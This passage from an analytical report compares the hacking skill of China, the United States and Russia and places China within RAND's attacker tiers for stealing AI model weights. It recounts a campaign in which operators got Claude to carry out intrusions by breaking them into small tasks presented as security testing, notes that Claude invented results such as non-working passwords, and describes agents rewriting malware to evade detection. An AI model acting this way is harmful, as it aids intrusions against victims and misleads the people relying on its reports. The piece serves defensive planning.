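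These men were serving intelligence officers on an important mission, so Russia can't blame their conduct on badly paid contractors. The mission was risky in any case, because hacking a building's Wi-Fi requires someone to go there, but the officers added to the risk unnecessarily by keeping the taxi receipt.

Snake's operators and developers were less disciplined than the quality of the software would suggest. They encrypted its messages with a key that was much too short. In some apparently rushed installations, they forgot to remove the names and comments that programmers leave in their code, which helped investigators understand it. Early developers had filled the program with private jokes and taunts aimed at security researchers. CISA also found that some FSB operators used Snake expertly while others seemed not to know its more advanced functions. The FSB had trouble spreading expertise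 between its offices. Chinese groups seem to have a similar problem, as they share good exploits more easily than they spread good working habits.

### China's accusations against the NSA

China has published its own accounts of American mistakes. In September 2022 the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Centre (CVERC), a Chinese government agency, accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military and aerospace research. According to CVERC, nearly all the intruders' activity took place during American office hours, and none of it on American public holidays. CVERC also claimed that an operator ran a script without adjusting its settings, which produced an error message revealing the name of a directory on the attacker's own computer.

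CVERC said many of the tools matched those the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Chinese authorities used a similar argument in October 2025, when the MSS accused the NSA of spying on the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. The ministry said the intrusion began in 2022 with several employees' phones, and that the NSA later used 42 hacking tools. Chinese analysts connected one of them to a leaked NSA framework.

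The accusations are plausible. A Chinese university that works for the armed forces is an obvious target for the NSA, and so is a centre whose clocks other systems depend on. Western analysts also use working hours as evidence, as Mandiant did in the BRICKSTORM investigation. But the Chinese agencies released too little of the original logs and malware for outsiders to repeat the analysis, and the United States has not confirmed either operation.

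The similarity to leaked tools is also weak evidence. Since 2017 anyone has been able to download those tools, including someone who wanted to imitate the NSA or fabricate an NSA intrusion. Even an honest investigator could have found another country's hackers using the leaked tools. The error message would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see the original record.

If both Chinese accounts are accurate, American operators work office hours and sometimes forget to change a setting. That would be unsurprising, and their mistakes would be much closer to the repeated password in UNC3886's rootkits than to QTFY's PayPal records. The accounts would also show that Chinese investigators can detect NSA operations inside China. But both come from a government that benefits from portraying the United States as the real aggressor, so they should carry little weight in a comparison of skill.

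### Chinese copies of NSA tools

There is better evidence that Chinese hackers have encountered NSA operations. At least two Chinese groups used exploits from the NSA-linked Equation Group before the Shadow Brokers published anything.

Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) describes a group also known as APT3. Researchers have linked the group to the MSS, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. On 31 March 2016 Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation backdoor, against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked a Belgian educational institution. Buckeye's version was apparently newer than the one the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, and had an extra layer of disguise that Equation's developers may have written.

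Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two flaws that Microsoft did not know about. Equation had also exploited one of them. Exploiting that flaw required knowing how the victim's computer had arranged its memory. Equation got this information through other flaws, while Buckeye used the second flaw in its tool, a zero-day of its own. In September 2016 Buckeye introduced a much better version of the tool that worked on more kinds of Windows.

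Symantec does not know how Buckeye obtained the material. It thinks the group may have recorded the network traffic from an Equation attack and rebuilt the tools from that. An insecure NSA server or a disloyal insider would also explain it, but the technical evidence for those is weaker. Buckeye never used the larger framework that Equation's operators used to control their exploits, which suggests that it had obtained only a few pieces.

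The second copy came from APT31, another Chinese group. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) compared its exploit, Jian, with Equation's EpMe. An intruder who already had access to a Windows computer could use either to take complete control of it. Equation had EpMe by 2013. APT31 had copied it by October 2014 and used its version until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the exploit, so APT31 had probably used its copy of the American tool against an American target.

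Itkin and Cohen found the same arbitrary values in both programs, including two characters that mean nothing together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They also showed that APT31 had obtained the files themselves, not just a recording of network traffic. APT31 might have captured them when Equation attacked a Chinese network or another network that APT31 was watching, or it might have broken into Equation's servers.

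APT31's developers don't seem to have fully understood the code they had. Jian contains instructions for Windows 2000, which never had this flaw. Equation's code included them because EpMe shared parts with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 also started renumbering some values but stopped halfway, so zero meant both "invalid" and a legitimate version of Windows. A note in the code wrongly calls the flaw an "overflow". Itkin and Cohen think the developers were afraid of breaking code that worked.

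### Whether copying shows a lag

Buckeye's copy is good evidence of skill. Someone had to notice the attack, extract the useful parts, and find a new flaw to replace a missing piece. Rebuilding a tool from traces of its use is harder than downloading it. If the group did work from recorded traffic, China also had people who could recognise an NSA attack in progress, which very few defenders could do at the time.

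Jian, APT31's copy of an Equation exploit, is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of American and Chinese code. It shows that APT31 was good at capturing code but weaker at engineering. Equation's developers had a common framework that let them reuse parts across several exploits and many versions of Windows, which Itkin and Cohen had rarely seen in Chinese work. They examined a Chinese exploit from 2018 that supported only one version of Windows, with the necessary values written directly into the code. That may have been all the operators needed, but together with the mistakes in Jian it suggests that these Chinese developers were behind Equation's in the middle of the last decade.

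Copying alone doesn't prove that Chinese groups lag behind, because the NSA seems to have done it too. Kaspersky found that Equation had captured an Internet Explorer exploit from the group behind the 2009 attack on Google and reused it against government users in Afghanistan. Most investigators attribute the Google attack to China, and Google has linked Storm-0558 to it. The NSA could certainly find its own browser flaws, so it presumably copied this one to save effort or confuse investigators, and Chinese groups had the same reasons to copy.

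The copies also make counts of zero-days by country less reliable. Microsoft attributed the flaw that Jian exploited to APT31, and nobody corrected the record for about four years. During that time, anyone counting zero-days by country would have credited China with a flaw that the NSA had found and used first.

All these cases date from 2018 or earlier. They are evidence that China was then behind in some kinds of software engineering, but UNC3886 and the BRICKSTORM operators have since done much better work than Jian.

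### The three sides on six measures

The ratings below describe the best known teams unless the cell says otherwise. The confidence level reflects how well public evidence supports each rating today. It is lower for the United States because the best documented US tools are more than ten years old.

| Measure | China | United States and allies | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws | Very good, with an unusually large supply (high confidence) | Excellent (medium confidence) | Good (medium confidence) |
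| Implants | Very good, especially in firewalls and hypervisors (high confidence) | Excellent (medium confidence) | Very good, with Snake as the best example (high confidence) |
| Staying hidden | Very good (high confidence) | Excellent (medium confidence) | Very good (high confidence) |
| Operational security | Excellent in the BRICKSTORM campaign, poor among many contractors (high confidence) | Very good in operations, but with a disastrous loss of tools (medium confidence) | Very good in SolarWinds, poor in The Hague (high confidence) |
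| Targets and use of data | Very good choice of targets, with little known about use (medium confidence) | Very good choice of targets, with little known about use (low confidence) | Very good choice of targets, with little known about use (medium confidence) |
| Consistency between teams | Low (high confidence) | Probably high (low confidence) | Low to moderate (medium confidence) |

The rating for American consistency is mostly an inference. Equation used the same exploit library in tools built years apart and checked its victims before installing more powerful malware, which suggests common standards. But the public has seen the work of only a few American and allied teams, and a careless team might have gone unnoticed because none of its victims published what they found.

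### China compared with Russia

In espionage, the best Chinese teams are probably as good as the best Russian ones. Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key about as selectively as the SVR used SolarWinds. UNC3886 needed rare knowledge of closed products to build its implants, and the BRICKSTORM intruders kept their operations against different victims separate at least as carefully as the SVR did. China also probably has a larger supply of zero-days than Russia.

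Russia has a longer record of keeping one advanced tool working. No single Chinese implant is publicly known to have stayed in use as long as Snake did. Chinese groups tend to share tools or replace them, which may suit their larger market better. It is hard to say which approach is more skilful without knowing how much intelligence each produced.

Both Russian and Chinese hacking are uneven in quality. Most observers place Russia among the leading hacking powers despite the officers caught in The Hague and the jokes in Snake's code, and the same standard should apply to China. China probably has more poor teams than Russia mainly because it has more teams.

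Sabotage is the exception, because China has no publicly known destructive attack comparable to Sandworm's power cuts or NotPetya. Gaining access to a network, as Volt Typhoon has, is only the first step in such an attack. Sandworm's code for its 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid was faulty, and its April 2022 attempt failed despite years of practice on that grid. Chinese teams may have rehearsed on equipment at home, and Beijing has had strong reasons not to attack anyone's power supply in peacetime, so their ability is unproven but not necessarily worse than Sandworm's.

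### China compared with the United States

The comparison with the United States is harder because public evidence mostly limits it to today's Chinese hackers and the NSA of about 2013. The best Chinese teams now look close to that standard on several measures. UNC3886 hid below the level that ordinary security software can inspect, as Equation did, though in firewalls and hypervisors instead of hard drives. The BRICKSTORM operators avoided reusing servers between victims, a practice that would have made Equation harder to trace.

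China still has no known equivalent of the most demanding American work. Equation's module could alter drives from a dozen manufacturers at a time when hardly anyone else could alter one. Stuxnet's developers combined new exploits with detailed knowledge of a secret industrial process and caused physical damage without being noticed for months. A Chinese team may have done something equally difficult that nobody has found, but so may the NSA, which has had more than a decade to improve since its tools leaked.

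The public record also covers only a few American operations, most of them exceptional, because Kaspersky and a few other firms wrote about the malware that astonished them. Comparing only each country's best cases partly corrects for this.

The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the best Chinese teams have greatly narrowed the gap with the NSA since APT31 copied code it did not fully understand, but not the Dutch claim that they have closed it. The MIVD may know enough about the NSA's current abilities to call the two countries level, but outsiders cannot check this from the published cases. The Americans were ahead in the one area where the public can compare code line by line, but that code is over ten years old.

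## Placing China among the attacker tiers used by AI developers

To plan their defences, AI developers need to know whether a Chinese service could mount an operation that would get through them, and how likely it is to do so. They don't need to know whether China's best hackers equal the NSA's. They worry most about the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

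### Five tiers of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attacks into five operational capacities, from OC1 to OC5, and gives rough figures for the people, time and money involved in each.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
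| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

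The figures are comparisons, so an OC4 operation is about as capable as one by 100 such people, whether or not exactly 100 take part. The number of people grows tenfold from OC4 to OC5, and the budget grows a hundredfold. Attackers in both tiers include spies and people who can break into buildings, and they have a state's legal protection and its ability to intercept communications. OC5 attackers also have infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

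RAND expects the top cyber nations to be able to run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the upper limits for staff and budget, 100 OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation.

The top tier's figure of 1,000 people refers to a single operation, but it is easy to misread as the size of an organisation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, for example, describes the top attackers as spy organisations with upwards of 1,000 personnel. A service that spread 1,000 hackers over 50 targets would have only 20 for each.

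### Five levels of defence

Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. To define these levels, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each tier. Eight were probably infeasible for OC3 and below but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only against criminals may overlook them.

SL3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and an intruder has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. It has four layers because these attackers may know several zero-days at once. The hardware also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

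SL5 has eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. Even so, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top benchmarks are therefore a compromise between their views, and a company that met all of them could still misjudge how secure it is.

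*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same attacker tiers. The paper draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and lists 44 ways to obtain insights, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into a careless conversation.

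Insights are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, which a company can keep on a few guarded machines, but an insight may fit into a few sentences, and many employees may need it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing information into compartments so that no single employee can give away everything. At ISL4, employees accept strict rules on foreign travel and report their relationships. At ISL5, they can't work on protected insights from home, and the company may house them on site.

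Stolen weights are useful immediately, but the model goes out of date. A stolen training method can improve every later model if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. The experts at the workshop considered human spying the most serious threat to such methods. China's ability to steal them is therefore hard to judge from the public record of its hacking, which contains little evidence of how well it recruits people to spy.

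### What an operation needs to reach OC5

The tiers classify individual operations, and a country's services can run an OC2 operation and an OC5 operation on the same day. The uneven quality of Chinese groups therefore doesn't rule out a Chinese operation in the highest tier. A developer worried about OC5 is asking what China's best people could do together if Beijing gave them several years.

OC5 is also a threshold. RAND compares the attackers' expertise with what the public knows, not with what the NSA can do. Suppose one could score operations on a single scale, with OC5 starting at 100. If the best American operation scored 150 and the best Chinese one 105, both would be OC5, although the Americans would be far ahead. The gap would not move China down to OC4, but it would matter to a defender, since a system that stops an attack scoring 105 might fail against one scoring 150.

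The OC5 threshold may be lower than the figure of 1,000 people suggests. The definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" that size, so the numbers are upper limits. An operation by 300 experts with $50 million is too big for OC4, so a literal reading puts it in OC5. A planner could reasonably treat it as a borderline case, but a system built only to stop 100 people with $10 million might fail to stop it.

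If the Dutch judgement that China is probably level with the United States is right, China can almost certainly reach OC5, because nobody doubts that the United States can. Even if China is behind the United States, it could still have reached OC5.

### People, expertise and access

China almost certainly has enough people and money. RAND cites a statement by then FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, 1,000 people would be less than 6% of the total. China publishes no budget for hacking, but RAND also cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on it. China has a vastly larger economy and could spend $1 billion over several years.

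Finding 1,000 suitable people and getting them to work together is harder. The talent is spread across many services and companies, which sometimes compete, and no public case shows them working together on anything like this scale. Silent Train shows that a Chinese group can run a disciplined programme for about three years, but nobody outside knows how many people it took.

The evidence that China meets the conditions is weakest for expertise years ahead of the public. The clearest known example of such expertise, the Equation Group's hard-drive module, is American. UNC3886's VMware malware and Storm-0558's theft of Microsoft's signing key surprised very good defenders. But a method can be new to its victims without being years ahead of what other researchers could do, and the theft of the key may have taken little skill.

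AI developers rely heavily on cloud systems, so a thief would benefit from knowing a lot about login systems, hypervisors and network equipment. Chinese teams have surprised defenders in these fields, and some are probably ahead of public knowledge, though perhaps by months rather than years.

Better evidence may exist that outsiders never see. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason not to rule China out of OC5, but on its own it is no reason to put China there, because the same argument applies to any secretive country with a hacking service. The case for China depends on both this secrecy and the advanced work that investigators have seen.

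China meets the condition of human and legal access more easily. The MSS does ordinary spying as well as hacking, so it could try to bribe or blackmail an AI company's employee, or get someone hired there. Chinese law gives the state early reports of software flaws, and the state's hackers face little danger of arrest at home. Salt Typhoon's access to telephone companies may also have let Chinese services listen to people far outside China.

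China's large electronics industry may also help it tamper with hardware before delivery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence. A state with such an industry has more opportunities for this than most. There is little public evidence that China has used such access against AI companies, so this point mainly concerns its capability.

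### Known Chinese activity around AI companies

The known attempts against AI companies and the people around them were much less ambitious than an OC5 operation. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had emailed its employees earlier that year. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file containing spyware. OpenAI said its defences had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. The pretext was reasonably good, since ChatGPT users have a reason to write to OpenAI, but an OC2 operation could have done the same.

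Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the next major case, an attack by GTG-1002, a group that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's model that can write and run programs, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

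GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, so each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the result for two to ten minutes.

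Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check everything, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

Anthropic calls the operation "highly sophisticated", but the details are more mixed. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, public tools and wrote their own code to connect them. The resulting system was inventive for its time. The individual break-ins look more like OC3 work, though a group that can attack 30 targets at once and hand its access to other teams is probably part of a larger organisation.

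The operators weakened their own security by working through an American company that could examine their requests and close their accounts. The company mapped the campaign within ten days. A service that put stealth first would have used a model on its own computers. This group may have decided that speed was worth the risk, or it may have had no comparable model of its own.

Anthropic's account contains no malware samples or server addresses that outsiders could check, and the company saw only what passed through Claude. Anthropic also benefits when people regard Claude as powerful, although it had little reason to invent the detail that Claude fabricated results.

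In 2026, China-linked hackers used borrowed names to contact American policy researchers who write about AI, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts, according to DiMolfetta's *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* gives two examples. In February the hackers posed as an Anthropic executive and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. They also posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and invited American lawyers to join a nonexistent AI policy committee, and a later message carried malware.

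Proofpoint, which discovered the campaign, did not confirm any break-ins. It calls the group China-aligned (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). RBC-Ukraine reports that the Chinese government backs the group, an inference from how well the targets fit Beijing's interests. The hackers had researched their victims well, but their technical methods were ordinary.

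Chinese companies have also allegedly copied some abilities of American models without breaking in. They are said to have used distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned in September 2026 that Chinese firms were systematically doing this to leading American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the number of firms as six and the affected models as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

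The alleged volume has grown quickly. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

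These are accusations by a competitor, and Computer Weekly points out that American developers have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission. Distillation on this scale takes money, organisation and a steady supply of accounts, but little of the skill needed to steal model weights, so it is better evidence of what Chinese companies want than of how capable Chinese spies are.

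### Would Beijing make model weights a top priority?

An OC5 operation takes so much effort that a state can run only a handful at once. One against an AI developer would have to compete with Beijing's other targets, such as foreign leaders' messages, weapons designs and plans for a war over Taiwan.

The price is one reason to doubt that a $1 billion operation would target a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the operation would have cost about five times as much as training Gemini Ultra. Chinese companies also build capable models, and distillation gives them some of the benefits of theft at much lower cost and risk. A model stolen after three years of preparation might not stay ahead of its rivals for long.

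But a spy service has already trained its people and built its tools, so another operation can cost it far less than the full amount. If its operators stayed inside a developer's network, they could copy each new model as it appeared, along with the methods used to train it. Efficient training methods would be particularly useful to a country that lacks the best chips. The hackers could also use a stolen model that was good at finding software flaws.

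Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report on model weights, seems to take this motive seriously. According to AI Frontiers, he said that a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need SL5 only against a very capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. On that view, a developer should worry more about China than about an equally skilled state with less interest in AI.

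The public evidence shows strong Chinese interest in American AI, but does not show that stealing weights is already one of Beijing's top few aims. It could become one if Chinese leaders came to believe that a single model would give the United States a decisive military or economic advantage. A developer probably wouldn't hear about that change in priorities, and might not see signs of an attack until years after the operation began.

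### An invented year of 200 operations

A hypothetical example shows why this priority matters. Suppose Chinese services run 200 operations in a year, of which 180 are OC3, 19 are OC4 and one is OC5. OC3 operations would make up 90% of the total and an even larger share of the public record, because investigators detect the best operations least often.

A developer secure up to OC3 would have no reliable defence against 20 of the 200 operations, while a developer secure up to OC4 would be exposed to only one. But these totals cover all of China's targets, and most of the operations would be aimed at someone else.

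Suppose each of the 19 OC4 operations in a year has a 1% chance of targeting this developer. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17%, and it rises to about 62% over five years. A company like this should expect to face an attack that SL3 isn't built to stop. The figure of 19 is invented, and it is low compared with the estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year. With 100, the chance would be about 63% in a single year.

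With only one OC5 operation, the answer depends almost entirely on how likely Beijing is to choose this developer:

| Chance of being the OC5 target in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 67% |

China's skill is the same in all three rows, but a developer could ignore the risk in the first more easily than the risk in the third. A small company with an unremarkable model may belong in the first row. The company with the world's most capable model could belong in the third if Beijing has decided it needs that model. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can tell with much confidence which row applies, and that could change within a year.

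### What the developers promise

Several developers publish policies that match a model's dangerous abilities to the protection it needs. In 2024, RAND found that these policies often defined levels of protection by the attackers a company should be able to stop, but did not yet contain concrete security plans.

In the 2025 versions, developers promised fairly little protection against a state that had singled them out. The standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covered criminals, corporate spies, and state hackers who attacked many targets with known methods. It expressly excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic with new techniques or recruited its employees. In the RAND scheme, that is roughly protection against OC3 and the less selective state operations.

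Google DeepMind's policy used the RAND levels, recommending SL4 for a model that could automate AI research and lower levels for most other dangerous abilities. OpenAI's policy listed security practices for models in its "High" risk category without tying them to a RAND tier. It said development of models in the next category up, "Critical", should halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

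These promises are hard to rank because they differ in kind. DeepMind named the most demanding level but presented it as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic was clearer than the others about which attackers it did not expect to stop. OpenAI promised to stop work in some circumstances but did not specify the standard for resuming. None of the three promised to withstand an OC5 operation. Such a promise would not have been credible, because experts had called SL5 unachievable a year earlier. Companies often revise these policies, so the promises of 2025 may no longer apply.

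Some companies are hiring people who know how states attack. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The same article quotes the head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that large technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries. The hiring fits the SL4 benchmark, which calls for a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. It suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, but a few recruits from the CIA don't make up for missing layers of security.

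### The price of planning for OC5

Full protection against OC5 would interfere with a developer's ordinary business. The company earns money by letting millions of people use its model over the internet, but the weights are safest on an offline machine. Its researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from several areas, which strict compartments are meant to prevent. Requiring government-style clearance could also exclude many foreign researchers.

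The technical side may have become easier since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies can already use proven technology to build very secure facilities for running models. But such facilities would have limited connections, software that rarely changes and tight control over who can enter. The paper recommends them for national security work, emergencies and trial projects. A company could therefore protect a few especially dangerous models this way long before it could protect a product with millions of users.

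A simple calculation can show when extra security is worth its cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an OC5 attack, *r* the amount by which the extra security reduces the attack's chance of success, and *L* the loss if it succeeds. The extra security saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the model would cost $20 billion and that moving from SL4 to SL5 reduces an attacker's chance of success from 80% to 30%, so *r* is 0.5. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the extra security is worth $10 million a year. At 1 in 50 it is worth $200 million, and at 1 in 5, $2 billion.

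A company that counts only its own losses in this calculation will spend too little on security. Theft would lose it customers and its lead, but other people would bear much of the harm if someone used the stolen model to attack hospitals or build weapons. Caution also makes sense because a company can relax excessive security later, even though it won't recover the lost time, but it can't take back copied weights.

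People who object to SL5 reasonably reply that losing time can be very harmful if a less careful competitor gets ahead, and that a company gains nothing by slowing its own research to guard against an attack that never comes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was costly and that defending against top attackers required it, but they disagreed about whether particular secrets justified it.

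Preparation partly answers this objection and costs less than full protection. Secure buildings, staff vetting and trustworthy suppliers can take years to arrange, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the highest levels to plan for them now. A developer could aim for SL4, begin the slowest parts of SL5 and reserve the most disruptive rules for its most dangerous models. For a moderate cost, it would avoid starting from nothing if Beijing's priorities changed. A developer that cannot reach SL5 would still have good reason to adopt SL4, since OC4 attacks are by far the more frequent even in the invented example.

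When developers plan their security, underrating China is riskier than overrating it by a similar amount. A developer that wrongly assumes China can't run OC5 operations may have defences that weren't designed to stop them. Preparing for OC5 also helps against OC4 operations, insiders and other capable states, so it is useful even if China can't reach that level. A leading developer should therefore treat China as able to run OC5 operations, while being much less certain of being targeted by one.

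### When AI agents do some of the work

RAND uses the number of experts to help place attackers in tiers, but AI agents now do some of the work those experts did. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people did perhaps 10–20% of the work. If the AI's share had been as good as human work, ten people could have done the work of 50 to 100, which would lift an OC3-sized team close to OC4. But the model invented some results, which suggests that the gain was smaller in 2025.

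Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports larger gains since then. Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individuals. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to run an "exploit foundry".

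AI provides labour and technical knowledge, which were only part of what separated OC5 from the lower tiers. A criminal with a good model still can't place an employee in a data centre, order a manufacturer to cooperate or count on a government's protection from arrest. The remaining advantages belong mostly to states, and China has them. CyberScoop's summary of the report, that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers, is therefore too broad if skill includes everything in the OC5 definition.

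States can use the same agents. Anthropic describes a Russian operation, consistent with the SVR group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if any did, rewrote it until none did. Programmers could do this work, but few services have enough of them to do it for every tool in every operation.

The tiers still measure what an operation can achieve, because they are defined as "comparable to" a number of experts, but they have become a less reliable guide to who can achieve it. A developer can no longer assume that a small criminal group will stay in OC3, or judge an attacker's tier by counting the people involved. The experts' estimates of which attacks are feasible for each tier also need updating more often, and the estimates for attacks on model weights date from 2024.

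For China, the bigger change may be in the number of top-tier operations. An attacker can mount OC5 operations against only a few targets, partly because highly skilled people are scarce. If AI agents let China mount five such operations a year instead of one, and each had a 1 in 50 chance of being aimed at a particular developer, the developer's yearly chance of being a target would rise from 2% to almost 10%, even though it was no higher a priority for Beijing.

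AI agents also help defenders. Anthropic's investigators, for example, used Claude to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 campaign. But attackers can use agents to rewrite malware automatically, which weakens any defence that depends on recognising it. Agents help attackers much less against a network with no outside connection, or hardware that physically limits how fast model weights can leave. As AI does more of the work of hacking, developers should increasingly prefer those measures, even though they interfere most with the developers' own work.
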